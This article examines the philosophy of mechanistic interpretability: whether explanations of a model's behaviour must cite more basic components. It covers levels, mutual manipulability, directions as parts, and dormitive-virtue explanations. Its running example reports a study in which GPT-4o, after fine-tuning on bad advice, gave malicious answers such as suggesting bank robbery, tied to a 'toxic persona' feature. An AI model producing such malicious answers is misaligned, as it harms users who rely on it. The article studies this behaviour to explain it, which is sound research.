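# The basicness requirement: whether an explanation of model behaviour must go through lower-level components

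## What the requirement says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks to explain what they do. The basicness requirement is the condition that, in these explanations, whatever explains a behaviour must be more basic than the behaviour. Philosophers of science and interpretability researchers have made this demand in several forms, some far stricter than others, but the term "basicness requirement" is not established and has no known author.

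The requirement applies to explanations such as "the model gives malicious answers because its malicious-persona feature is active". This example simplifies a finding by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that, after training on bad advice, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found an internal pattern, which they called a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the models' answers more malicious, and weakening it made them less so.

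The phrase "malicious-persona feature" can be read in two ways, and how much the sentence adds to the observation that the model gives malicious answers depends on which is meant. If the phrase is short for "whatever inside the model makes it give malicious answers", the sentence adds only that the cause lies inside the model and not, say, in a hostile prompt. If it names one particular pattern of numbers in one particular layer, the sentence adds much more, because anyone with access to the model can then look for the pattern in harmless conversations, remove it, or try to find out what sets it off.

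### The parts of a model

Most of the models these researchers study are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the network uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that each layer multiplies its input by. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

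A layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector at a pronoun, for instance, can take up information from the noun it stands for. A block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by weights, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again. A neuron is one unit in the middle of that block, and its activation is a single number. Heads and MLPs alike add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer k as

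h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where hₖ is the residual stream after layer k. The state at any depth is therefore the original token vectors plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far, which makes it possible to ask what one head contributed.

Early researchers looked for neurons that each represented a single property, but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions, and so store them in overlapping patterns. Researchers then turned to directions, which are vectors in the space of a layer's activations. The dot product of a direction with the layer's current state measures how far the state extends along that direction. One direction might track whether the text is in French, although no single neuron does.

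The word "feature" covers several of these things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. An older ambiguity is whether the word refers to an internal pattern or to the property the pattern represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses philosophers' terms for these, calling the pattern the "vehicle" and the property the "content". In the sentence about the malicious persona, only the vehicle can be active, because only the vehicle has a place in the network and a strength. But the vehicle is named after its content, which is one way a word describing the behaviour can end up in the explanation of that behaviour.

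The learned dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction in the set is called a latent. The autoencoder that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents, one of which was the toxic persona. A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out some computation. Its nodes are heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

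Two kinds of experiment, ablation and steering, appear throughout this research. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero, and observes what changes. In steering, the experimenter adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the model's activations and observes how the output changes.

### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim defined the explanandum as a sentence describing the phenomenon, and the explanans as a set of true sentences, at least one of them a law of nature, from which the explanandum logically follows. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel used "explanandum" for either the sentence or the phenomenon. This looser usage suits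 work on neural networks, where the explanandum is usually something a trained model does.

The explanandum still needs to be stated carefully, because it can be a single event or a regularity, and an explanation of one may not explain the other. An example of an event is that GPT-4o, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The related regularity is that it gives malicious answers to a wide range of prompts. "Malicious" also needs a definition. Wang and colleagues counted an answer if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical actions, but not if it merely expressed a wish for more power.

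A true description of something need not explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species with perfect accuracy without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a web page on standards in the field, argues that much published work on networks also describes without explaining. Its example is the claim that a certain attention head copies a name to the output. According to the page, this claim only describes what the head did on the inputs tested. An explanation would identify the property of the head's weights that forces the copying and the conditions under which the copying would fail.

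### Four questions about an explanans

We can ask four questions about a proposed explanans for a model's behaviour: does it exist in the model, does it affect the output, does the account built on it match what the model computes, and is it more basic than the behaviour?

Whether a component exists can be hard to establish, because the method used to find components affects which ones are found. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a sparse autoencoder does not give the only possible decomposition of a layer's activity. A latent may reflect the network or choices made in training the autoencoder.

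A network can contain information that has no effect on its behaviour. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a property from a model's activations, and probes succeed even for linguistic properties that the model does not need for its task. To test for an effect, researchers therefore use ablation and steering. These methods can also mislead, and Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further downstream, so it exaggerated the region's own role. In transformers, later components partly compensate for an ablated head, which can also distort the results.

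An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but misdescribe how the model computes them. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition could always give the same answers as one that looks them up in a table. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own. The difference matters in practice. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), mentions two research teams whose explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task both looked valid but contradicted each other.

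None of these tests settles basicness, as an invented case shows. A small model's state at a certain layer consists of two numbers, a and b, which the later layers turn into an answer. Let M be the set of all states that the later layers turn into a malicious answer. A researcher says that the model gave a malicious answer because its state was in M.

The state exists and is in M, which is by definition the set of states that lead to malicious answers. The researcher has therefore said that the model gave a malicious answer because it was in a state that leads to one. The definition also guarantees that moving the state out of M always removes the malice and that moving a harmless state into M always produces it, a cleaner result than most real experiments give. The account matches the computation too, if coarsely, since the model passes through this state on its way to the answer and its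 later layers turn states in M into malicious answers.

Now a second researcher works out that the later layers produce a malicious answer exactly when a + 2b is greater than 3. The state (2, 1) gives 4, so the answer is malicious. Lowering b by one gives 2, so the answer is harmless. This formula picks out the same set M, but unlike the first researcher, the second could have been wrong and can use the formula to predict the answer for states nobody has tried.

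### Three readings of "more basic"

On the independence reading of the requirement, the weakest of three, it must be possible to specify the explanans without mentioning the behaviour it explains. The formula a + 2b > 3 is more basic than the malicious answers only in this sense. A direction given by its coordinates formally meets this condition, though this is open to doubt when researchers chose the direction for its effect on that behaviour.

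Many explanations satisfy the independence reading, including "The model gives malicious answers because engineers trained it on wrong advice about car maintenance." That may well be the right answer for someone asking what went wrong in training, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the model when a user types a question.

The component reading requires the explanans to be a working part, or an organised set of parts, of the system that shows the behaviour. Such explanations are constitutive, meaning that they account for what a whole does by what its parts do, whereas the car-maintenance explanation cites an earlier cause. In the invented model, a constitutive explanation might cite three components. An attention head supplies a value, a, which is high when the conversation reads like crime fiction. A neuron supplies another value, b, which is high when somebody asks for money. A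 neuron in a later layer adds a to twice b and switches on when the total exceeds 3, which makes words such as "rob" and "counterfeit" more probable.

This idea of explanation is familiar among philosophers of science. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook want researchers to explain AI systems as biologists explain organisms, by the organised activities of the components that matter to their functioning. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When a paper label reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and pointing out that the label influenced the result does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained it by finding neurons that respond both to images and to writing. These neurons can be described without mentioning the mistake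 about the apple, and knowing about them helps researchers predict similar mistakes with other objects.

The component reading is stronger than the independence reading. A working part has its own inputs, outputs and operation, which a researcher can describe without describing what the whole system does. If researchers can say only that a supposed part makes the model malicious, they have not yet identified the part. So anything that counts as a component can be specified independently. But some things that can be specified independently, such as a history of bad training data, are not part of the model.

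The reduction reading adds a further demand: the explanation must continue down to a most basic level. After citing the attention head that supplies a, one would have to explain how the head does so through its own parts, then explain those parts, and so on until nothing remained to take apart. In a transformer, the natural place to stop is the individual weights and the arithmetic done with them, unless one insists on explaining the hardware as well. An explanation that went this far would also satisfy the component reading, because it would cite working parts at every step. But many explanations satisfy the component reading and stop much earlier. For example, Hu and colleagues cite a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a clause, and its nodes are whole attention heads.

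Few people who work on these questions defend the reduction reading in full. Williams and colleagues reject it, arguing that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms and that no single level has a special claim to the name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know every weight in a neural network and can compute every activation exactly, yet still do not understand the system. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) likewise treats neural networks as showing a limit of naive reductionism. The example does not quite refute the reduction reading, which requires the whole path from the behaviour down to the weights and not just a list of the weights. It does show that knowing the lowest level is not enough to explain the behaviour.

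### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability as a whole comes close to the requirement. They count an explanation as valid in the field if it meets four conditions. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network and not the surrounding software that picks words from the network's probabilities or connects it to tools. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it cites exist in the model and are not just fictions that help somebody predict it. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it identifies the relevant components, their organisation and their interactions, and follows the process step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. And it must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could fail.

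Requiring explanations to be falsifiable rules out some of what the independence reading rules out. It excludes the first researcher's proposal, because the claim that states in M lead to malicious answers cannot be shown to be false. But it excludes only the emptiest explanations. It allows the claim "the model gave a malicious answer to this question about money because it gives malicious answers to most questions about money", which a few hundred test questions could show to be false. The independence reading forbids that claim because it explains a malicious answer by more malicious answers.

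The causal-mechanistic condition is the closest to basicness, and it is very close to the component reading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to exclude explanations that rest on statistical correlations, purposes (the heart exists to pump blood) or general laws, which leaves explanations in terms of parts and what they do.

Requiring steps without gaps is different from requiring basicness, because the steps run from the input to the output through the layers in order, not down to lower-level components. A chain of features, each activating the next, could lead from prompt to answer without going below the level of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't ask for a lowest level either. They list as a possible limit of the field that low-level explanations may be hard to turn into higher-level ones, much as nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. In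 *Evaluating Explanations* they then rank valid explanations by virtues such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, and do not include basicness.

The definition also does not specify how small the steps must be. "The prompt activates the malicious-persona feature, and the feature produces malicious answers" is a causal chain with two steps. Some readers will be satisfied with steps of that size, but those who want to know how a vector in a middle layer produces advice about robbing banks will find a gap in the second step.

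## What makes one thing lower-level than another

The component reading and the reduction reading both assume that some things are at a lower level than others. Scientists use the word "level" in many ways, however, so an explanation can move to a lower level in one sense but not in another. In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver separates these senses by asking what is being ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level.

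### Senses of "level"

Size is the simplest way to rank things into levels, but it is a poor guide to explanation because things of very different sizes often affect each other. Ranking by size puts puffins and porcupines at roughly the same level, with hydrogen atoms far below them. In Craver's example, a five-millimetre louse attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale. The louse is much smaller, but describing it wouldn't explain how the whale swims.

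People also rank scientific disciplines, with physics at the bottom and the social sciences at the top. In 1958 Oppenheim and Putnam divided the world into six levels, from elementary particles up to societies, and assigned each its own science. Craver replies that sciences and levels do not match up. Cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists all study cells, while neuroscience covers everything from ions to behaviour. So the fact that "persona" is a psychologist's word and "activation" an engineer's doesn't show that activations are at a lower level than personas.

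Levels of abstraction rank descriptions of a single thing. For example, the temperature of soup consists in the motion of its molecules, so "hot" and "full of fast-moving molecules" describe the same soup. Craver repeats a story about an early edition of the *Betty Crocker Cookbook* that mistook the heat for an effect of this motion. It apparently explained that microwaves make the molecules rub together and that the friction heats the soup. David Marr's levels of computation, algorithm and hardware, as Craver understands them, also describe one system in three ways.

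"Higher" can also mean later in a sequence. Vision researchers call the brain area MT higher than the area V1 because signals reach it later, but V1 is not a part of MT (Povich and Craver, 2017, *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*). Similarly, layer 30 of a transformer comes after layer 3 and may respond to more complicated properties of the text, but it does not contain layer 3. Someone who explains a pattern in layer 30 by patterns in layer 3 has described its causes but not its parts.

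### Levels of mechanisms

The component reading needs levels of composition, on which a part is lower than the whole it helps to make up. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) define X as lower than S if and only if X is a component in the mechanism for something S does. The mechanism's components are the entities and activities that, organised as they are, amount to S's doing it.

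Craver and Bechtel use the example of the eye, which turns light into signals in the optic nerve. Its components include the lens, which focuses the light, and the retina, which converts it. The retina's components include rod cells, and a rod cell's components include rhodopsin, a substance that absorbs light and sets off reactions that close the cell's sodium channels. Craver and Bechtel add that in practice scientists stop when they reach parts they find unproblematic or have no tools for taking apart, usually after only a few levels.

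A component of S must be a working part of S, not just something inside it, and must work with the other components in some organised way. Craver says that we could divide his dog Spike into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections, but these slices are not components because they do not correspond to anything Spike does. Parts without organisation form only an aggregate, such as a pile of sand, whose mass stays the same however we rearrange the grains. If we moulded the cells of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region that helps rats learn mazes, into some arbitrary shape, their total mass would also stay the same, but they would no longer help the rat find its way.

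Levels in this sense apply only within a single mechanism. Craver argues that although the hippocampus and a kidney's filtering units are both made of cells, we can't sensibly rank one above or below the other, because the filtering units are not part of the hippocampus and contribute nothing to what it does. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampus, but not at a lower level than the kidney.

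By the same reasoning, a neuron in GPT-4o has no level relation to an attention head in Claude. Even within one transformer, neurons are not lower-level than attention heads, because they are part of the MLPs, not the heads. Both are lower-level than any behaviour they help the model produce.

The ranking also depends on which activity we want to explain. A cell may be a component in some of a hippocampus's activities but not others. In the invented model from earlier, an attention head supplies a high value when the conversation reads like crime fiction, and the head is a component in the model's giving malicious answers. If the model can add two-digit numbers without any contribution from that head, the head is not at a lower level than the adding, although it is in the same network.

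Craver concludes that being at the same level has no significance on this account. Suppose a mechanism has components X and Y, and Y has a component P. Neither X nor Y is part of the other, so we might put them at the same level. Craver accepts the odd result that X would then be at the same level as P too, since neither is part of the other, even though P is lower than Y.

This means that things are basic only relative to a particular behaviour or mechanism. An explanans can be more basic than the behaviour it explains, and under the reduction reading, an explanation can be required to reach the lowest level of a given mechanism. But neurons and features have no fixed place on a single scale that covers all models.

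The independence reading is compatible with having to mention a behaviour to say which parts count as components, because we need the behaviour only to choose the parts. An anatomist picks out the lens because it matters for seeing, and can then describe its shape, position and effect on light without mentioning sight.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver proposes a test for whether something is a component, which he calls mutual manipulability. If X is a part of S, and changing what either one does changes what the other does, then X is a component in the mechanism for S's activity.

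*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Experimenters can disable a sensory neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs up untouched. They can also touch the head and record whether the neuron fires. Interpretability researchers have equivalents of all three experiments. They ablate a component, steer the model, and record activations while it responds to different prompts.

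The test has to run in both directions because each direction excludes things that the other would count as components. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person performs a mental task, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing it, so Craver does not count the rise as a component. Nobody can complete words in a memory test without a beating heart, but starting the test leaves the heart beating much as before, so Craver treats the heart as a background condition.

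Passing the test is enough to show that something is a component, but a component can also fail it. Craver and his co-authors give two examples. Pedalling a bicycle doesn't change its bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the axle between the pedals, yet without the bracket pedalling wouldn't move the bicycle. Removing one kidney may not measurably change the concentration of the blood, because the other kidney takes over.

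Both exceptions have counterparts in transformers. Later components partly compensate for an ablated head, as one kidney does for the other. The weights are like the bottom bracket, since they stay the same whatever the prompt. If researchers change the model's behaviour only by changing the prompt, mutual manipulability can pick out activations as components but not individual weights. This is awkward for anyone using the test to support the reduction reading, which would most naturally stop at the weights.

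Critics object that mutual manipulability confuses constitution with causation. Craver took his idea of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which testing whether X influences Y requires changing X without affecting Y by any other route. Nobody can do that with a whole and its parts, because whatever changes the worm's movement, for example, also changes what some of its parts do. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, therefore hold that the interventions Craver's test requires are impossible, and Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, agrees. Craver himself denies that wholes and their parts can cause one another, quoting David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence does not cause speaking its first half.

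In reply, Craver, Glennan and Povich drop the idea of intervening on the whole. They describe the worm's response as a process that starts with the touch and ends with the backward movement, so every experiment is an intervention at some point in that process. The touch makes the neuron fire, and the firing helps cause the movement. On this revised account, a component is whatever lies causally between the start of the process and its end. This gives the component reading a way to separate parts from earlier causes. The output of an attention head comes between the prompt and the answer, whereas training on bad car-maintenance advice ended before the prompt arrived.

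The revised account also requires the component's activity to be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all the experiments. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but that is not evidence about its role in the response to a hair. The same condition makes sense for steering. If a feature's strength never exceeds 5 on ordinary prompts, and a researcher has to push it to 50 before the answers turn malicious, the researcher has not shown that the feature contributes to malice on ordinary prompts.

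Baumgartner and Casini are not satisfied. They complain that constitutive explanation has now become a kind of causal explanation, and that a test which components can fail will never show that anything is not a component. They also construct a system with a part that passes every experiment although it never carries any influence from the start of the process to the end. This can happen when background conditions differ between experiments:

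- In one background, the part is on whatever the input, and switching it off stops the output.
- In another, the input cannot switch the part on, but an experimenter who does so gets the output.
- In the remaining background, the input does switch the part on, but the output depends entirely on a different route.

A researcher who ablated a feature in coding prompts, steered it in casual conversation and recorded it in fiction could make this mistake. To avoid it, Baumgartner and Casini suggest keeping the background fixed, blocking the other route and seeing whether changing the input still changes the output.

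The complaint about causal explanation is only a minor problem for the component reading, which can accept causes as long as they are parts of the model operating between prompt and answer. A bigger problem for the basicness requirement is that empty explanations can also meet it. Prompts can move the invented model's state into or out of M, the set of states that lead to malicious answers, so "the state was in M" cites something causally between the prompt and the answer.

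### Is a direction a part?

Neurons and attention heads are clearly parts of a transformer, because its design fixes where each one is, what it takes in and where its output goes. Features are harder to classify. According to Williams and colleagues, a core working assumption of mechanistic interpretability is that features are the fundamental components of networks, and Barez and colleagues accept features as nodes of a circuit alongside attention blocks and MLPs. But a feature is often a direction in activation space, and it isn't obvious that a direction is a component.

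Take a layer of three neurons with activations (2, 0, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The layer's reading along this direction is the dot product:

0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0

The first neuron contributes 1.2 and the third contributes 0.8. The second contributes nothing, whatever its activation. Other states also give a reading of 2.0. In the state (0, 0, 2.5), for example, all of it comes from the third neuron.

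The property view, as we can call it, is that the reading is a property of the whole layer. The layer's parts are its three neurons, and the reading summarises their activations, as a country's average income summarises its inhabitants' incomes. One argument for this view is that we can take a reading along any direction. For example, the same activations give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 along (0.8, 0, −0.6). There are infinitely many directions, but a layer of three neurons surely doesn't have infinitely many parts.

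On the part view, some directions are parts, though unusual ones. Craver points out that a synapse consists of the end of one neuron, a patch of another and the gap between them. It counts as a component because these pieces together transmit a signal, even though it is neither a cell nor part of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) likewise allows components that have no single location. Structural decomposition divides a mechanism by physical features such as size and shape, while functional decomposition divides it by the roles that parts play. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies this distinction to AI. A direction could be a part in the functional sense.

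The part view needs a way to choose among the infinitely many directions, and the rest of the network can supply one. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. It responds identically to (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2.5) because both give a sum of 2, so its response depends on the reading along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and not on how much each neuron contributes to it. If no later component computes the combination (0.8, 0, −0.6), the reading along that direction is just a number that an observer can calculate.

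Stuart Glennan has proposed a stricter criterion for parts, that it should be possible, in principle, to take a part out of its mechanism and study it in another context. A researcher could copy a neuron and its weights into another network, but couldn't take out a direction without changing the neurons. To remove the direction from (2, 0, 1), we subtract 2.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is (1.2, 0, 1.6), and get (0.8, 0, −0.6). This changes both contributing neurons and gives the third a negative activation, which it could never have in normal operation if the layer's nonlinear function returns only zero or positive numbers.

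Directions can also interfere with one another. Adding one unit of (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the layer's state raises its reading along (0, 0.6, 0.8) by 0.64. If a network stores more properties than it has dimensions, its directions cannot all be at right angles, so some interference is unavoidable. This interference would disqualify directions as parts if parts had to be completely independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Glennan's requirement may be too strong even for some biochemical mechanisms. A weaker standard requires only that interactions within parts be stronger than interactions between them. Directions nearly at right angles have a better chance of meeting it.

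The two views also differ on whether it matters that sparse autoencoders don't decompose a layer in a unique way. This is harmless on the property view, since a layer can have many properties at once, but on the part view, two autoencoders trained on the same layer may produce conflicting lists of its parts. Hu and colleagues therefore call features "underdetermined" as mechanisms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the many uses of "feature" to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse networks.

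One explanation of a model's malicious answers is that its malicious-persona feature is active. On the part view, this explanation cites a component once someone has shown which earlier components produce the feature's reading and which later ones respond to it. On the property view, the component is the layer, and the explanation is about a state of the layer. It can still go down a level, because Craver's definition covers the properties and activities of components as well as the components themselves. The layer is part of the model, so the layer's high reading can be at a lower level than the model's malicious behaviour.

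But being in M is also a property of the layer. Someone who holds the property view must therefore ask for more than a property of a layer, most obviously an account of how the neurons produce the reading and how later components turn it into an answer. A defender of the part view would want most of the same evidence. The two views differ mainly over whether the explanation must mention individual neurons.

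### Decompositions that cut across each other

If neurons and directions can both be components, they may not fit into a single hierarchy. The philosophers Dewhurst and Isaac argue that this problem can arise for mechanisms in general. Scientists divide a mechanism by function, asking what each thing takes in, what it puts out and what it affects. Philosophers of mechanism then arrange these things in levels, placing those that affect each other on the same level and their parts below. According to Dewhurst and Isaac, there may be more than one such arrangement, even for a single mechanism and phenomenon.

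Their example is one neuron making another fire. Usually the sending neuron releases chemicals that cross a synapse to the receiving neuron, which puts the two at the same level. But groups of neurons also generate electromagnetic fields, which can affect when nearby neurons fire (ephaptic coupling). If the sending neuron belongs to the group that generates the field, it is at a lower level than the field, because its activity helps make up the field. The receiving neuron interacts with the field, so it is at the field's level. The sending neuron is therefore both at the same level as the receiving neuron and at a lower level than it.

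There is evidence that ephaptic coupling occurs. In one experiment, slow waves of activity spread through hippocampal tissue that researchers had cut to rule out transmission across synapses. Researchers still dispute how much ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain. Dewhurst and Isaac concede that their example fails if it plays a role only in disease, because it would then be part of a mechanism for something else.

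Craver's definition can avoid the contradiction. The argument depends on placing two things at the same level whenever they affect each other, which his definition does not do. Craver and Bechtel accept that a virus can infect an elephant, and rule out causation only between a whole and its own components. By his definition alone, the sending neuron is at a lower level than the field, and neither neuron is at a lower level than the other.

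Dewhurst and Isaac answer that part–whole relations are of little use without functions. We can divide a grandfather clock into left and right halves, or into metal and wooden pieces, and only an interest in timekeeping makes the gears and weights the relevant parts. That seems right, but Craver already accepts that components depend on the activity to be explained. Their argument does, however, challenge the idea that each mechanism has one correct hierarchy of levels for researchers to discover.

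Features that span many neurons raise a similar problem. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights (1.1, 0, 0.8) and the activations are again (2, 0, 1). If we count by neurons, the first contributes 2.2 and the third 0.8, for a total of 3.0. But the weights are also the sum of (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is the feature's direction, and (0.5, 0, 0). We can therefore also say that the feature contributes its reading of 2.0 and the first neuron separately contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, for the same total. In this mixed count, the first neuron acts on the later neuron both directly and as part of the feature, much as a brain cell may act both across a synapse and through a field.

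A synapse and a field are separate physical routes, so an experimenter can cut one and leave the other. But the network has one set of weights and one sum, which the two counts divide differently. No experiment on the later neuron alone could show that either count is right. Evidence from elsewhere might favour the feature, for instance if earlier components always raised the first and third activations together in the ratio 3 to 4.

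A neuron is therefore at a lower level than a feature only in a decomposition that treats the feature as a component in its own right. Someone explaining the model's behaviour may cite neurons, features or both, but has to keep track of which. Otherwise they may count the same 1.2 twice, once as the first neuron's contribution and once as part of the feature's. Craver's definition doesn't specify which decomposition to use, and Franklin-Hall has raised the choice of level as an objection to mechanistic accounts of explanation in general.

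## Explanations that repeat the behaviour

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask him why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud and admit him. "Virtue" here means a power, so his answer is that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. An explanation is dormitive, in this sense, if it cites only a power to produce the behaviour it should explain.

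Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects similar complaints from writers of the period. Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke thought that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. Nicolas Malebranche objected that philosophers credited fire with a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening or softening things. According to *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012), Blaise Pascal mocked the opening virtue of keys and the attractive virtue of hooks.

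The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), describes the candidate as changing only the grammar, replacing the predicate "puts people to sleep" with the abstract noun "dormitive virtue" without changing the thought. Peirce presents this as the standard view, which he held himself before reconsidering it.

The complaint can be turned into an argument for the basicness requirement:

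1. Nothing explains itself.
2. Describing a behaviour in other words does not explain it.
3. Someone who can say of an explanans only that it produces the behaviour has described the behaviour in other words.
4. So it must be possible to specify an explanans without mentioning the behaviour.
5. So an explanans must be at a lower level than the behaviour.

The argument supports line 4, which is the independence reading, well but with some qualifications. Line 5, which the component and reduction readings depend on, does not follow.

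### Why nothing explains itself

Hempel and Oppenheim tried to state exactly what a ban on self-explanation rules out. In their account, the explanans of a particular event combines a general theory with some particular facts. The explanandum must follow from the two together, but not from the particular facts alone. The law of gravitation and the fact that Mary is blonde and blue-eyed together entail that Mary is blonde, but they don't explain it, because the fact about Mary entails it without the law.

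This condition excludes the claim that the invented model gave a malicious answer because its state was in M, the set of states that its later layers turn into malicious answers. Hempel and Oppenheim require us to replace defined terms with their definitions before we apply the test. "The state was in M" then becomes "the state was one that the later layers turn into a malicious answer". The malicious answer follows from this without any generalisation about how the layers behave. By contrast, a being 2 and b being 1 does not entail a malicious answer unless we add the generalisation that the later layers produce one whenever a + 2b is greater than 3.

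Forbidding every overlap in content between an explanans and its explanandum would be too strict. Suppose we explain why Laura fell asleep by saying that she took opium and that everyone who takes opium falls asleep. "Laura took opium" and "Laura fell asleep" both entail "Laura took opium or fell asleep", so they share content. Hempel and Oppenheim state a theorem that this happens whenever an explanation of a particular event needs a particular fact. They decline to set a limit on the overlap because they think any limit would be arbitrary.

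Hempel and Oppenheim also require that, if the theory is true, we can verify the particular facts without verifying the explanandum. Without this condition, a law could "explain" an unrelated fact. For example, the law that all metals conduct heat well entails that if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well. We could then add as a "particular fact" that if this conditional is true, Mount Everest is snowcapped. The law and the added fact together entail that Everest is snowcapped, and neither does so alone. But anyone who accepts the law can check the added fact only by checking whether there is snow on Everest.

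For a neural network, this suggests a practical test of whether we can establish that a feature is active without checking if the answer is malicious. We can if we know the feature's direction, because we can then compute its reading from the prompt before the model produces a word. But if we know only that the state belongs to M when a malicious answer follows, we have to run the later layers and look at the answer.

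Hempel and Oppenheim's formal conditions cover only explanations of particular events, but interpretability researchers usually want to explain regularities. Hempel and Oppenheim say in a footnote that they left regularities out because they had no general criterion for telling a real explanation of a law from a pointless one. We can explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion by deriving them from Newton's laws, but we can also derive them from a statement that merely combines Kepler's laws with Boyle's law about gases, which is pointless as an explanation. In the same way, we could "explain" why a model gives malicious financial advice by saying that it gives malicious financial advice and writes good French.

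### Descriptions of inputs and outputs

Philosophers of mechanism instead ask whether an account of a regularity describes anything inside the system. If it covers only a mechanism's inputs, its outputs, and what alters the relation between them, they call it a phenomenal model. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, uses "global model" for a similar kind of account, a single principle connecting a system's inputs to its outputs. She reports the mechanists' complaint that such a model treats the system as a black box.

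A phenomenal model of a chatbot might be a formula that predicts the probability of a malicious answer from the topic of the question and the wording of the developer's instructions. The formula could be very accurate, and a company could use it to decide which questions to block, but it would not explain why the chatbot's answers vary with the topic and the wording.

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) compare such models to the dormitive virtue. Their example from neuroscience is the claim that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has the function by which memories are encoded. They consider it nearly a truism that merely redescribing a phenomenon does not explain it.

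Whether a description is empty depends on the question it is meant to answer. Siegel and Craver illustrate this with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R a constant. If Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer and it pops, the law helps explain why, because we can use it to work out how the gas would have behaved if she had heated it less. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates the expansion in mathematical form. To explain that, we need to describe what the molecules do.

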